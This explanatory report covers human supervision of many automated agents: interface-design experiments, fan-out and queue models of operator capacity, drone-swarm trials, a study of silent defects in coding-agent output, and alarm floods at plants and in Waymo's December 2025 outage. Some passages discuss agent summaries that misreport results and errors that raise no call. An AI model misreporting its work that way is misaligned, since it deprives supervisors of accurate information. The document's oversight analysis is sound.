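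Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, a University of Idaho thesis, tested three prototypes with 48 experienced control-room operators. Separate teams from the ASM Consortium had designed them:

- Calm Water shows a coloured tag only when a reading leaves its normal range. The further the reading has moved, the further the tag sits from the centre.
- Heat Map uses coloured gauges, with indicators for present and past conditions.
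- Visual Thesaurus uses different gauge shapes, including one for levels, and coloured outlines that show each gauge's state.

The operators watched a simulated crude-oil process for deviations while keeping a second, unrelated system running properly on another screen. The second task made the test more realistic, since operators usually have other work to do, and it let Vargas gauge how much attention each overview required. A session took about two hours, including training.

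Operators detected deviations most accurately with Calm Water, and did better on part of the second task with it than with Heat Map. They generally preferred Calm Water and liked Heat Map least. They responded most slowly and reported the highest workload with Visual Thesaurus, but it showed some benefit for understanding the state of the plant, and their comprehension with it improved from the first trial to the second.

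The best display for spotting a deviation was not clearly the best for understanding it. Two hours of use favours whichever display is quickest to learn, and the improvement with Visual Thesaurus suggests that the ranking might change after a few weeks. Calm Water also relies entirely on the software to recognise deviations, since no tag appears on the screen for one the software misses.

Vargas discusses the prototypes in terms of ecological design, but the thesis did not compare an ecological display with a conventional one. It provides evidence about how to draw an overview. The Halden experiment could not separate the effect of how an overview is drawn from the effect of what it shows.

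### Sensors and the cost of the analysis

The accuracy of a mass balance depends on the measurements used to calculate it. Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, studied this with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some versions of the ecological display calculated flows and balances from dedicated sensors, while others derived them from measurements taken further away.

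The ecological display appeared to support diagnosis when it had dedicated sensors. With distant measurements, it still helped people detect faults and reason about them in general, but they diagnosed them less accurately and could blame the wrong part. Sensor failures did not harm steady control with either the ecological or the conventional display. Reising found that neither display was superior on average for diagnosis or control.

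A display for AI agents similarly depends on the source of its data. The program that ran the tests is something like a dedicated sensor. "All tests passed" is more likely to mislead if the display takes it from the agent's summary instead, because the summary is further from the event.

The analysis also takes a long time. *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* (Lau and Jamieson, 2006) describes the work on one of the three sections into which the team divided the secondary side. An analyst with no previous knowledge of nuclear plants needed about three months, with ten days of help from a process expert, to produce seven abstraction hierarchies and seven models of how the parts connect. The analyst spent the most time on the level that contains the physical laws, because a newcomer finds those relations hard to learn and verify. If the other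 two sections took as long, the secondary side alone required about nine months of analysis before anyone drew a display.

Even then, the team left two waste-gas treatment systems out of the finished condenser display because the simulator did not model them well enough. The analysis also does not specify what a designer should draw. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007), in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, found the method's visual principles quite abstract and sometimes hard to apply.

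### Why industry has been slow

In 2008 Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had yet to adopt the method widely. In a journal article on the same experiment, *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008), they named the shortage of realistic tests as one obstacle. Such tests are hard to arrange because licensed crews are scarce. According to the OECD NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one crew took part in studies at the Halden laboratory in 2022 and seven in 2023. By that standard six crews is a normal sample, but a small basis for changing a control room.

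The way nuclear plants modernise makes ecological displays harder to adopt. The OECD Halden Reactor Project report explains that American plants had mostly replaced old instruments piece by piece, because larger changes carry technical, regulatory and financial risks. A plant that replaces one panel at a time has little occasion to analyse a whole system from its purpose downwards, as ecological design requires. Large overview screens, another of the Halden laboratory's ideas, spread further. The report describes them on an offshore oil platform and says that paper-making and power-grid companies had drawn on Halden's experience with them. The only ecological displays it describes are prototypes in the simulator.

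The wide use of conventional displays doesn't necessarily mean they work better. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* (2015) reports on visits to three refineries with different control systems. None of the systems helped operators make decisions. They supplied data that operators had to combine themselves, much as in the leak example, where every gauge looked normal.

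Proponents of the method answer part of this criticism by disputing what counts as an ecological display. In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), one of the method's developers describes the method as a process for exploring a kind of work and finding representations that help people think about it. He shows four interfaces from that process and asks whether the reader can see a common form. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* goes further and predicts that the word "ecological" will become redundant as support for "productive thinking" becomes the normal aim of design. On this view, counting only the displays labelled "ecological" underestimates the method's influence. The argument is fair, but it makes the method harder to test, because defenders can blame a display's failure on poor exploration of the work and attribute an ordinary display's success to the same principles.

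Lau and colleagues concede that the Halden study's mix of ecological and traditional displays was not ideal for an experiment, but they note that real control rooms usually contain such mixes.

Proponents also point to the number of favourable studies. *Integrated System Design* cites controlled experiments in process control, neonatal intensive care, aviation and several other fields, and concludes that the method can uncover information that improves performance. The list includes the Halden and petrochemical studies, and papers by Reising and Penelope Sanderson, who supervised Reising's dissertation. It does not show how conditional some results are. The Halden advantage appeared in one of four combinations, and Reising's dissertation found no advantage on average.

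In *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed experiments on ecological interface design. They concluded that the method had been remarkably successful where physical laws constrain the work, as in process control, but that researchers had largely ignored work governed by people's intentions, such as searching for information. Most of what software agents do is of this second kind. For example, whether an agent edited the wrong file depends on what somebody wanted, not on a physical law.

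## How many unmanned vehicles one operator can handle

The Halden operators supervised one plant, but a person supervising several drones has to divide attention between machines that run into trouble at different times, so the number of machines matters as well as the quality of the display. Researchers have reported operators handling from one vehicle to more than 100, and most of that variation comes from differences in what the operator has to do for each vehicle.

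### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts with a simple robot that follows a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The robot makes progress just after an instruction, but the longer its user ignores it, the more likely it is to be stopped at an obstacle. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to understand the robot's situation and get it moving again.

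One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot occupies its user for IT of that. Its share of the user's time is therefore IT / (NT + IT). Dividing the whole of the user's time by this share gives the fan-out, or how many robots one person can keep busy:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each AI agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Each takes up 4/24, or a sixth, of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 6. At any moment, five agents are working while the operator deals with the sixth, which is the "+ 1" in the formula.

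Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see when a user starts thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people more robots than they can use, counting how many are active on average, and treating that number as the fan-out. The interaction time is then NT / (fan-out − 1), where NT is neglect time. Olsen and Wood used the same approach in *Fan-out*, computing interaction effort from measured fan-out and activity time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used robots' tolerance for neglect to work out how much free time an interface leaves for other robots or tasks.

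A longer neglect time can be worthless, even though it improves the formula's result. A robot that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so its user can ignore it for twice as long but gains nothing. More autonomy can also lengthen the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons independently for long periods but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions might take more time than the robot saves.

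Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer because the user has more to search through, and understanding takes longer because the user has to recall more about each robot after switching to it. Interaction time (IT) therefore grows with the fleet. They thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

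A display can shorten the search by automatically selecting which robot to show the user. If it shows each robot in turn, like a security monitor that cycles through cameras, it may be showing the wrong one when something happens. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even when the best response is to abandon it. A list of coding agents sorted by how long they have been stuck has the same weakness. Automatic selection can also make the next step harder, because the user may not know why that robot was selected.

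### When several agents call at once

The formula gives an ideal limit, in which agents never need attention at the same time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues criticised it in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) for assuming ideal conditions and ignoring false alarms, which take up the operator's time without returning any robot to work.

Even genuine calls for attention bunch together by chance. A small queue model shows how much that costs. It rests on these assumptions:

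- There are N identical agents, which work independently.
- Each agent works for a random time that averages 20 minutes, then calls the operator and stops.
- One operator handles one call at a time, in order of arrival, and a call takes a random time that averages 4 minutes.
- Both times follow an exponential distribution, so most are fairly short and a few are very long.
- The operator notices every call immediately and never takes a break. Every call is genuine, and a problem gets no worse while it waits.

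The queue has a finite size because a stopped agent makes no more calls. Let r = IT/NT, which is 0.2 here. The share of time when no agent needs attention is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ, summed from k = 0 to N

Each term gives the relative likelihood that exactly k agents have stopped. For six agents the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05, which add up to 5.21. P₀ is therefore 1/5.21, or 0.19, so the operator is busy 81% of the time.

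While busy, the operator returns an agent to work every 4 minutes on average, and that agent then works for 20 minutes. The operator is busy 81% of the time, so the average number of agents at work is 0.81 × 20/4, or 4.0. The other 1.96 agents, on average, are waiting for the operator or have the operator's attention. The operator finishes 0.202 calls a minute, so each call keeps an agent from working for 1.96/0.202 = 9.7 minutes. Subtracting the 4 minutes of interaction leaves a wait of 5.7 minutes.

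| Agents | Interaction time | Operator busy | Average wait | Agents working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 min | 60% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 min | 72% | 4.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4 min | 81% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
| 10 | 4 min | 98% | 16.7 min | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2 min | 79% | 3.5 min | 7.9 |

Going from six agents to ten raises the average number working by less than one and nearly triples the average wait. Adding more agents cannot raise the average number working above five, because even an operator who never rests can restart only one agent every 4 minutes. Waits also vary widely. With six agents, 28% of calls get an immediate response, but 21% wait more than ten minutes. With four agents, 8% wait that long.

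If a better display halves the interaction time, an average of 7.9 of the ten agents are working. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes would also keep 7.9 working, but agents would wait an average of 6.9 minutes for the operator instead of 3.5. Halving the interaction time is therefore better if slow responses are dangerous.

Few people could keep up the pace in the last 4-minute row for long. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In one of these studies, each operator used two screens to monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which were highly autonomous but could be redirected to new targets in flight, while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Although that study went up to 16, the paper reports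 a range of one to 12 aircraft that operators had managed in such simulations. In the queue example, a 70% limit would allow four agents instead of the six that the formula gives. Five agents would put the operator just over the limit.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models requests to human operators similarly, but assumes that calls arrive at a fixed rate however many are already waiting. On that assumption, six agents that each call every 20 minutes make 18 calls an hour. The operator can handle 15, so the backlog grows without limit. *SARC* concludes that an organisation deciding when its agents should ask for help must also decide how many people will be there to answer.

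Software agents probably fall somewhere between the two models. In the model used in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent with an unanswered question continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. Waiting therefore causes little delay at first, but an agent that runs out of independent work has to stop until it gets an answer.

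### Calls that nobody notices

In the queue model, an agent waits only because the operator is busy with another one. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits because the operator hasn't realised that it needs anything. Their version of the formula is

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

where WT is the total of both kinds of waiting. They present it as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person can control.

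They measured the waits in a simulation called MAUVE, in which each participant supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The participant had to change the plans when targets or threats changed, make sure the aircraft armed and fired at the right times, and answer questions from a simulated superior. Most of the 12 participants were military officers or trainee officers, and nine had some experience as pilots. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, they did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

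Each participant used one of four schedule displays, so only three people used each:

- The manual display listed the schedule in a table.
- The passive display drew the same information as a timeline.
- The active display also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and recommended changes.
- The superactive display used the timeline, but the software armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

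Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds when nobody noticed they were waiting. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the ratio between these averages is more informative than the times themselves. Unnoticed waiting made up 63% of the total delay Cummings and Mitchell measured in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The total included the time participants spent on the interactions themselves. In a typical unnoticed wait, a participant forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threatened area.

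Adding the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the superactive display, which did the most for the participant. The active display was meant to prevent overload but did badly. People who used it kept trying to perfect the schedule by following its recommendations, and missed aircraft that needed them. With three people per display, these differences may not hold up in a larger trial. The finding that unnoticed waiting dominated is better supported, since it appeared at both workloads and the share of unnoticed waiting didn't differ significantly between displays.

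The formula counts an unnoticed wait as time the operator is busy, but the operator is free during that wait. In the queue model with six agents, if the operator takes an average of ten minutes to notice each call, the number of agents working falls from 4.0 to 3.2. But the operator is busy 64% of the time, down from 81%, and a call waits 3.6 minutes after the operator notices it. A manager who judged the arrangement by workload and response time would conclude that it had improved.

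### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites. The robots looked for coded tags that represented clues, civilians, explosives and hostile fighters. On the main days of the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single commander used a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

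One person, the commander, gave the swarm its orders but did not steer the robots. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the job to that of a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. For example, the commander might order surveillance of a building, and the software would choose nearby robots with suitable cameras and plan their routes. Drones with low batteries could hand over to others automatically. The team prepared a mission plan in advance, and other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages by radio.

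To measure workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these into a score every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

Overload was much more common on 16 November, when the team had to launch every working robot immediately and keep as many as possible moving for visitors. During the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 scores (16%) showed overload. The highest score came while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked near the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their work or been put out of action by hostile tags. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after most visitors had left, while the commander was trying to count the active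 robots, those out of action and the drones that needed new batteries. In both cases, a better display might have shown the state of the swarm at a glance. Issuing orders also raised workload, especially when the commander picked individual robots.

The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a workload model. The noise meter failed during every shift, so they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. The algorithm was trained on a different task, a laboratory simulation of remotely piloted aircraft. Stress apparently raised some of the scores too. About a sixth of the scores came from shifts held in a hotel conference room because of rain, with only simulated robots.

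The trials also had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The trials show that one person can command a swarm of this size, which was in doubt before, but they provide little evidence about how a newly trained operator would do.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the gap between four aircraft and a hundred robots comes from how much each vehicle can do alone. A vehicle driven by remote control has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of about one. The aircraft in MAUVE could fly a route but needed a person to revise it. In OFFSET, a robot with a blocked path first tried to find its own way out, and the commander stepped in only if it stayed stuck.

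The number of vehicles one operator can handle also depends on what the operator has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones, but only when the job was to monitor their technical health. The researchers ran a second study, with ten experienced operators, to find out how many drones one person could handle when the job included the mission and the cameras. Similarly, a claim that someone "supervises 15 agents" is hard to interpret without knowing whether that person reviews the agents' work or just restarts agents that crash.

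The fan-out formula also assumes that the vehicles don't affect each other. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones manageable but had more trouble with more than six. The mission's complexity grew much faster than the number of drones, mainly because the drones interacted. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs that might get in each other's way from three to 15. Coding agents that edit the same files also interact, so answering one agent's question may create a problem for another. Interactions can also make many calls to the operator arrive at once, as when a mass launch in OFFSET left many robots blocking each other. Plant operators face a larger version of this problem in alarm floods.

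Commanding agents in groups reduces the number of things an operator has to supervise. The drone study put its aircraft into teams so that participants could manage each team's behaviour without directing every drone. When the OFFSET commander launched the swarm for the visitors, the opening plan contained eight tactics, each assigned to several robots, so the job was then closer to supervising eight groups than 91 robots. Grouping also works for software agents, for example when 40 agents make the same change to 40 projects. But a mistake in the shared instruction then reaches all 40, and a single status for the group can hide one agent that is doing something different.

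The number of vehicles one operator can handle also depends on how much harm a missed call does. OFFSET's robots cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each, and the mission could continue after hostile tags had disabled many of them. Losing an armed aircraft that flies into a threatened area while its operator is busy is much more serious. In the queue example, one operator can handle six agents if an idle agent wastes only its own time. If a ten-minute wait could do real damage, even four may be too many, because one call in 12 or 13 would wait that long. The system can limit the damage by stopping when nobody answers. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can review it in time. Allowing the action instead would remove human review when operators are busiest.

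### Errors that raise no call

All of these calculations assume that a robot signals the operator when it needs attention. The simple robot stops at a tree, and anyone looking at it can see that it has stopped. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a harder case, where a robot approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end. Its measured progress is excellent until it has to turn back. Their users often spotted such problems before the robot detected them, because they could see more of the surroundings. A person supervising a software agent has no comparable map to show that the agent is relying on a wrong assumption.

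*Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people find errors of this kind. Each of 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

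In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look again. But in only 35 cases, a test aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the result. One defect, for instance, made a billing function ignore refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would not expose it, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

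People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. A visible failure may also have made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at best.

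The tasks were short, the defects were deliberate, and the share of them that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the exact rate won't transfer to other work. A more general problem for the fan-out model is that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but the model would still give 7.9 working agents in the queue example whether a display halved the interaction time by making the problem clearer or by encouraging people to skim.

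Participants who fixed a silent defect also spent more of their time without typing than those who didn't (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell counted an operator as unaware of a problem whenever the problem was present and the operator was doing nothing visible, so some of the waiting time they attributed to unawareness may have been spent thinking. Software that measures a supervisor's attention by clicks would also count thinking as inattention.

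To add silent errors to the queue, suppose that one time in ten, an agent that goes wrong keeps working instead of stopping to call the operator. It produces bad work for two hours on average, until a test or a customer reveals the problem and the operator spends the usual 4 minutes on it. With six agents, every figure on a typical dashboard would look better than in the original example. The display would show 4.9 agents at work instead of 4.0, the operator would be busy 61% of the time, and calls would wait 3.3 minutes. But only 3.1 of the agents at work would be doing good work, while the other 1.8 would be doing bad work.

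The fan-out formula includes no time for finding such errors in agents that haven't called. In the original example with six agents, the operator has about 11.5 free minutes an hour. If a thorough check takes about as long as the successful tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, the operator can check one of the 12 stretches of work the agents finish each hour. With four agents, the operator can check two of nine, provided that calls don't interrupt the checks.

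Current systems suggest that neglect times are often short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These figures are only a rough guide to neglect time, because ten steps could take a minute or an hour. An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many such agents one person can supervise. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

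Supervisors' estimates of how many agents they can handle cannot replace measurements of what they miss. Participants in a trial of *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for running several coding agents, expected to supervise 1.44 more agents comfortably with it. However, *Looks Fine to Me* reported that confidence poorly predicted who had found the silent defects.

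## When one cause sets off hundreds of calls: plant alarms and stalled robotaxis

In the queue model, each agent runs into trouble separately, so calls to the operator bunch together only by chance. But agents that share a power supply, a street or a password can all run into trouble in the same minute. In industrial plants, a burst of alarms that arrives faster than an operator can read and act on it is called an alarm flood. Alarm floods contributed to two well-documented industrial accidents. In December 2025, the people who answer questions from driverless taxis in San Francisco faced a similar flood.

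### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell, the control system sent a signal to close the valve, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the light to mean that it had, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

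The water level in the pressuriser misled them too. Fearing that the system was filling up, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core uncovered and severely damaged it. If they had left the emergency supply alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

Other readings contradicted the light, but the operators had to find them among many alarms. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind and jammed at one point. The panels showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but they didn't directly show that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. An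 ecological display would have shown that relationship graphically.

The plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A similar incident had also happened at another plant, Davis-Besse, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators blocked the leak after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

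The operators also had poor training and confusing procedures, so it is hard to say how much the flood of alarms contributed. The valve light is a clearer lesson for agent displays. A label such as "email sent" or "change undone" has the same weakness if the software shows it when the agent issues the command, without checking the result.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the operators spent the next few hours trying to keep the plant running. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and again found a valve whose position was displayed wrongly. The outlet valve of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, could not drain, and eventually overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste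 gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act. Investigators found that many of the alarms were unnecessary and that 87% of the plant's alarms were high priority.

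In both accidents, the control room operators were wrong about the state of one valve. The flood of alarms came after the original fault and hid the evidence that could have corrected them.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (a British-based industry group), and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The table gives the figures for one operator from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

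| Measure | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable average | Fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes | About 6 an hour |
| Upper limit of what is manageable | About one per 5 minutes | About 12 an hour |
| Too many on average | More than one a minute | More than about 12 an hour |
| Burst | Under 10 in the 10 minutes after a major upset is manageable, over 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time |

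The guides need the last row because a plant can meet the average and still have floods. At six alarms an hour, an operator receives 144 a day. If 100 of them arrive in one ten-minute burst, the daily average is still acceptable, but the operator can't keep up. At Milford Haven, the alarm rate before the explosion was about 25 times the threshold for a flood.

These benchmarks reflect industrial experience with alarms that may take several minutes to handle. Designers should not copy them directly into a display for agents, where one call may need a single click and another an hour of reading. The distinction between an average rate and a burst still applies.

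### San Francisco: the cars that asked at the same time

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis reaches a traffic signal with no power, it treats the intersection as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm its interpretation of the situation. According to a letter from Waymo published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. They wait in a pool, answer a request from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool. An answer normally takes seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation on its own before the answer arrives.

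On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed public record is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state commission that regulates robotaxis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
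| About 3:00 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

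The cars coped fairly well at first. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars met more dark signals and sent more requests, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and the resulting backlog. The stopped cars added to the congestion, which presumably led other cars to send more requests.

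Waymo told the state that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. That is an average of about two stops per car, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The cars resumed driving by themselves after 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the other 60 or so. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, so the public cannot tell whether a typical one took three minutes or 40.

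The total of 1,593 stops gives little indication of the peak rate, and it leaves out every request that held a car for less than two minutes. The average of 2.4 stops a minute over 11 hours may therefore make the work sound easier for a few dozen people than it was.

The hotline, which was the backup channel, was overloaded as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

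SFMTA admits the harm is hard to measure, because a blackout causes traffic jams by itself and busy staff do not record every stopped car. It found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

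After the outage, Waymo announced an update that tells cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and extend its training for first responders. At the March hearing, it said it had added training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

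### Cars per remote assistant

The latest public staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but Waymo has not confirmed any such ratio. It treated the operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential in its letter to Senator Markey and declined to give it at the hearing.

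The figure of 43 cars per assistant is a rough guide at best. Some of the 3,000 cars are charging or in repair at any moment, so there are fewer than 43 on the road per assistant. But the 70 assistants include a specialist team for collisions and emergency services, and assistants are allowed to handle only the types of request they are certified for, so probably fewer than 70 are available to confirm a dark signal.

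The figures are also getting old, because Waymo has expanded since February, when it provided about 400,000 rides a week in six cities. In September it provided about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By then the company operated in 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, and did not publish exact fleet sizes.

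Even an exact ratio of cars to assistants would be hard to judge without knowing how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose this. Having 43 cars per assistant is generous staffing if each car requests help once a day, but it may be too many cars, even on a normal afternoon, if each requests help every ten minutes.

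### Why average demand misleads

Waymo says in its letter that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. That works well when cars need help for separate reasons. To see what a common cause does, suppose 800 cars each request help once every 100 minutes on average, and each answer takes half a minute. These numbers are invented because the real ones are secret. On average, the cars would send eight requests a minute and keep four assistants busy.

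If the requests are independent, the number of cars that need help at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here the average is 4, so the standard deviation is 2. With ten assistants on duty, more than ten cars would need help at once only about 0.3% of the time.

Now suppose the cars' requests are slightly correlated. If each of N cars needs help with probability p, and any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number that need help is

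N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With 800 cars and a correlation of only 0.01, the bracket comes to 9, so the standard deviation triples from 2 to 6. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by watching two cars. The extra variation is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. It may all come from one day with a power cut, so a planner who studies six months of request records may find no sign of it.

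Suppose the power cut affects 400 of the 800 cars, and each of them now sends a request after ten minutes of driving, then stops until it gets an answer. The other 400 cars still send a total of four requests a minute, which the assistants answer first. Ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so they can answer 16 from the outage area. Each answer gives one car another ten minutes of driving, so about 160 cars are moving at any time and 240 are standing still. The table shows this case and four ways to change it.

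| Change | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 240 | 15 min |
| Twice as many assistants | 360 | 40 | 1.1 min |
| Answers take half as long | 360 | 40 | 1.1 min |
| Cars ask half as often | 320 | 80 | 5 min |
| Remove 200 of the 400 cars | 160 | 40 | 2.5 min |

The last row shows the same ceiling as the queue model. Removing half the cars leaves just as many moving, and the extra 200 cars only added to the obstruction. A company loses little service by withdrawing cars early from an overloaded area, provided they can still get out.

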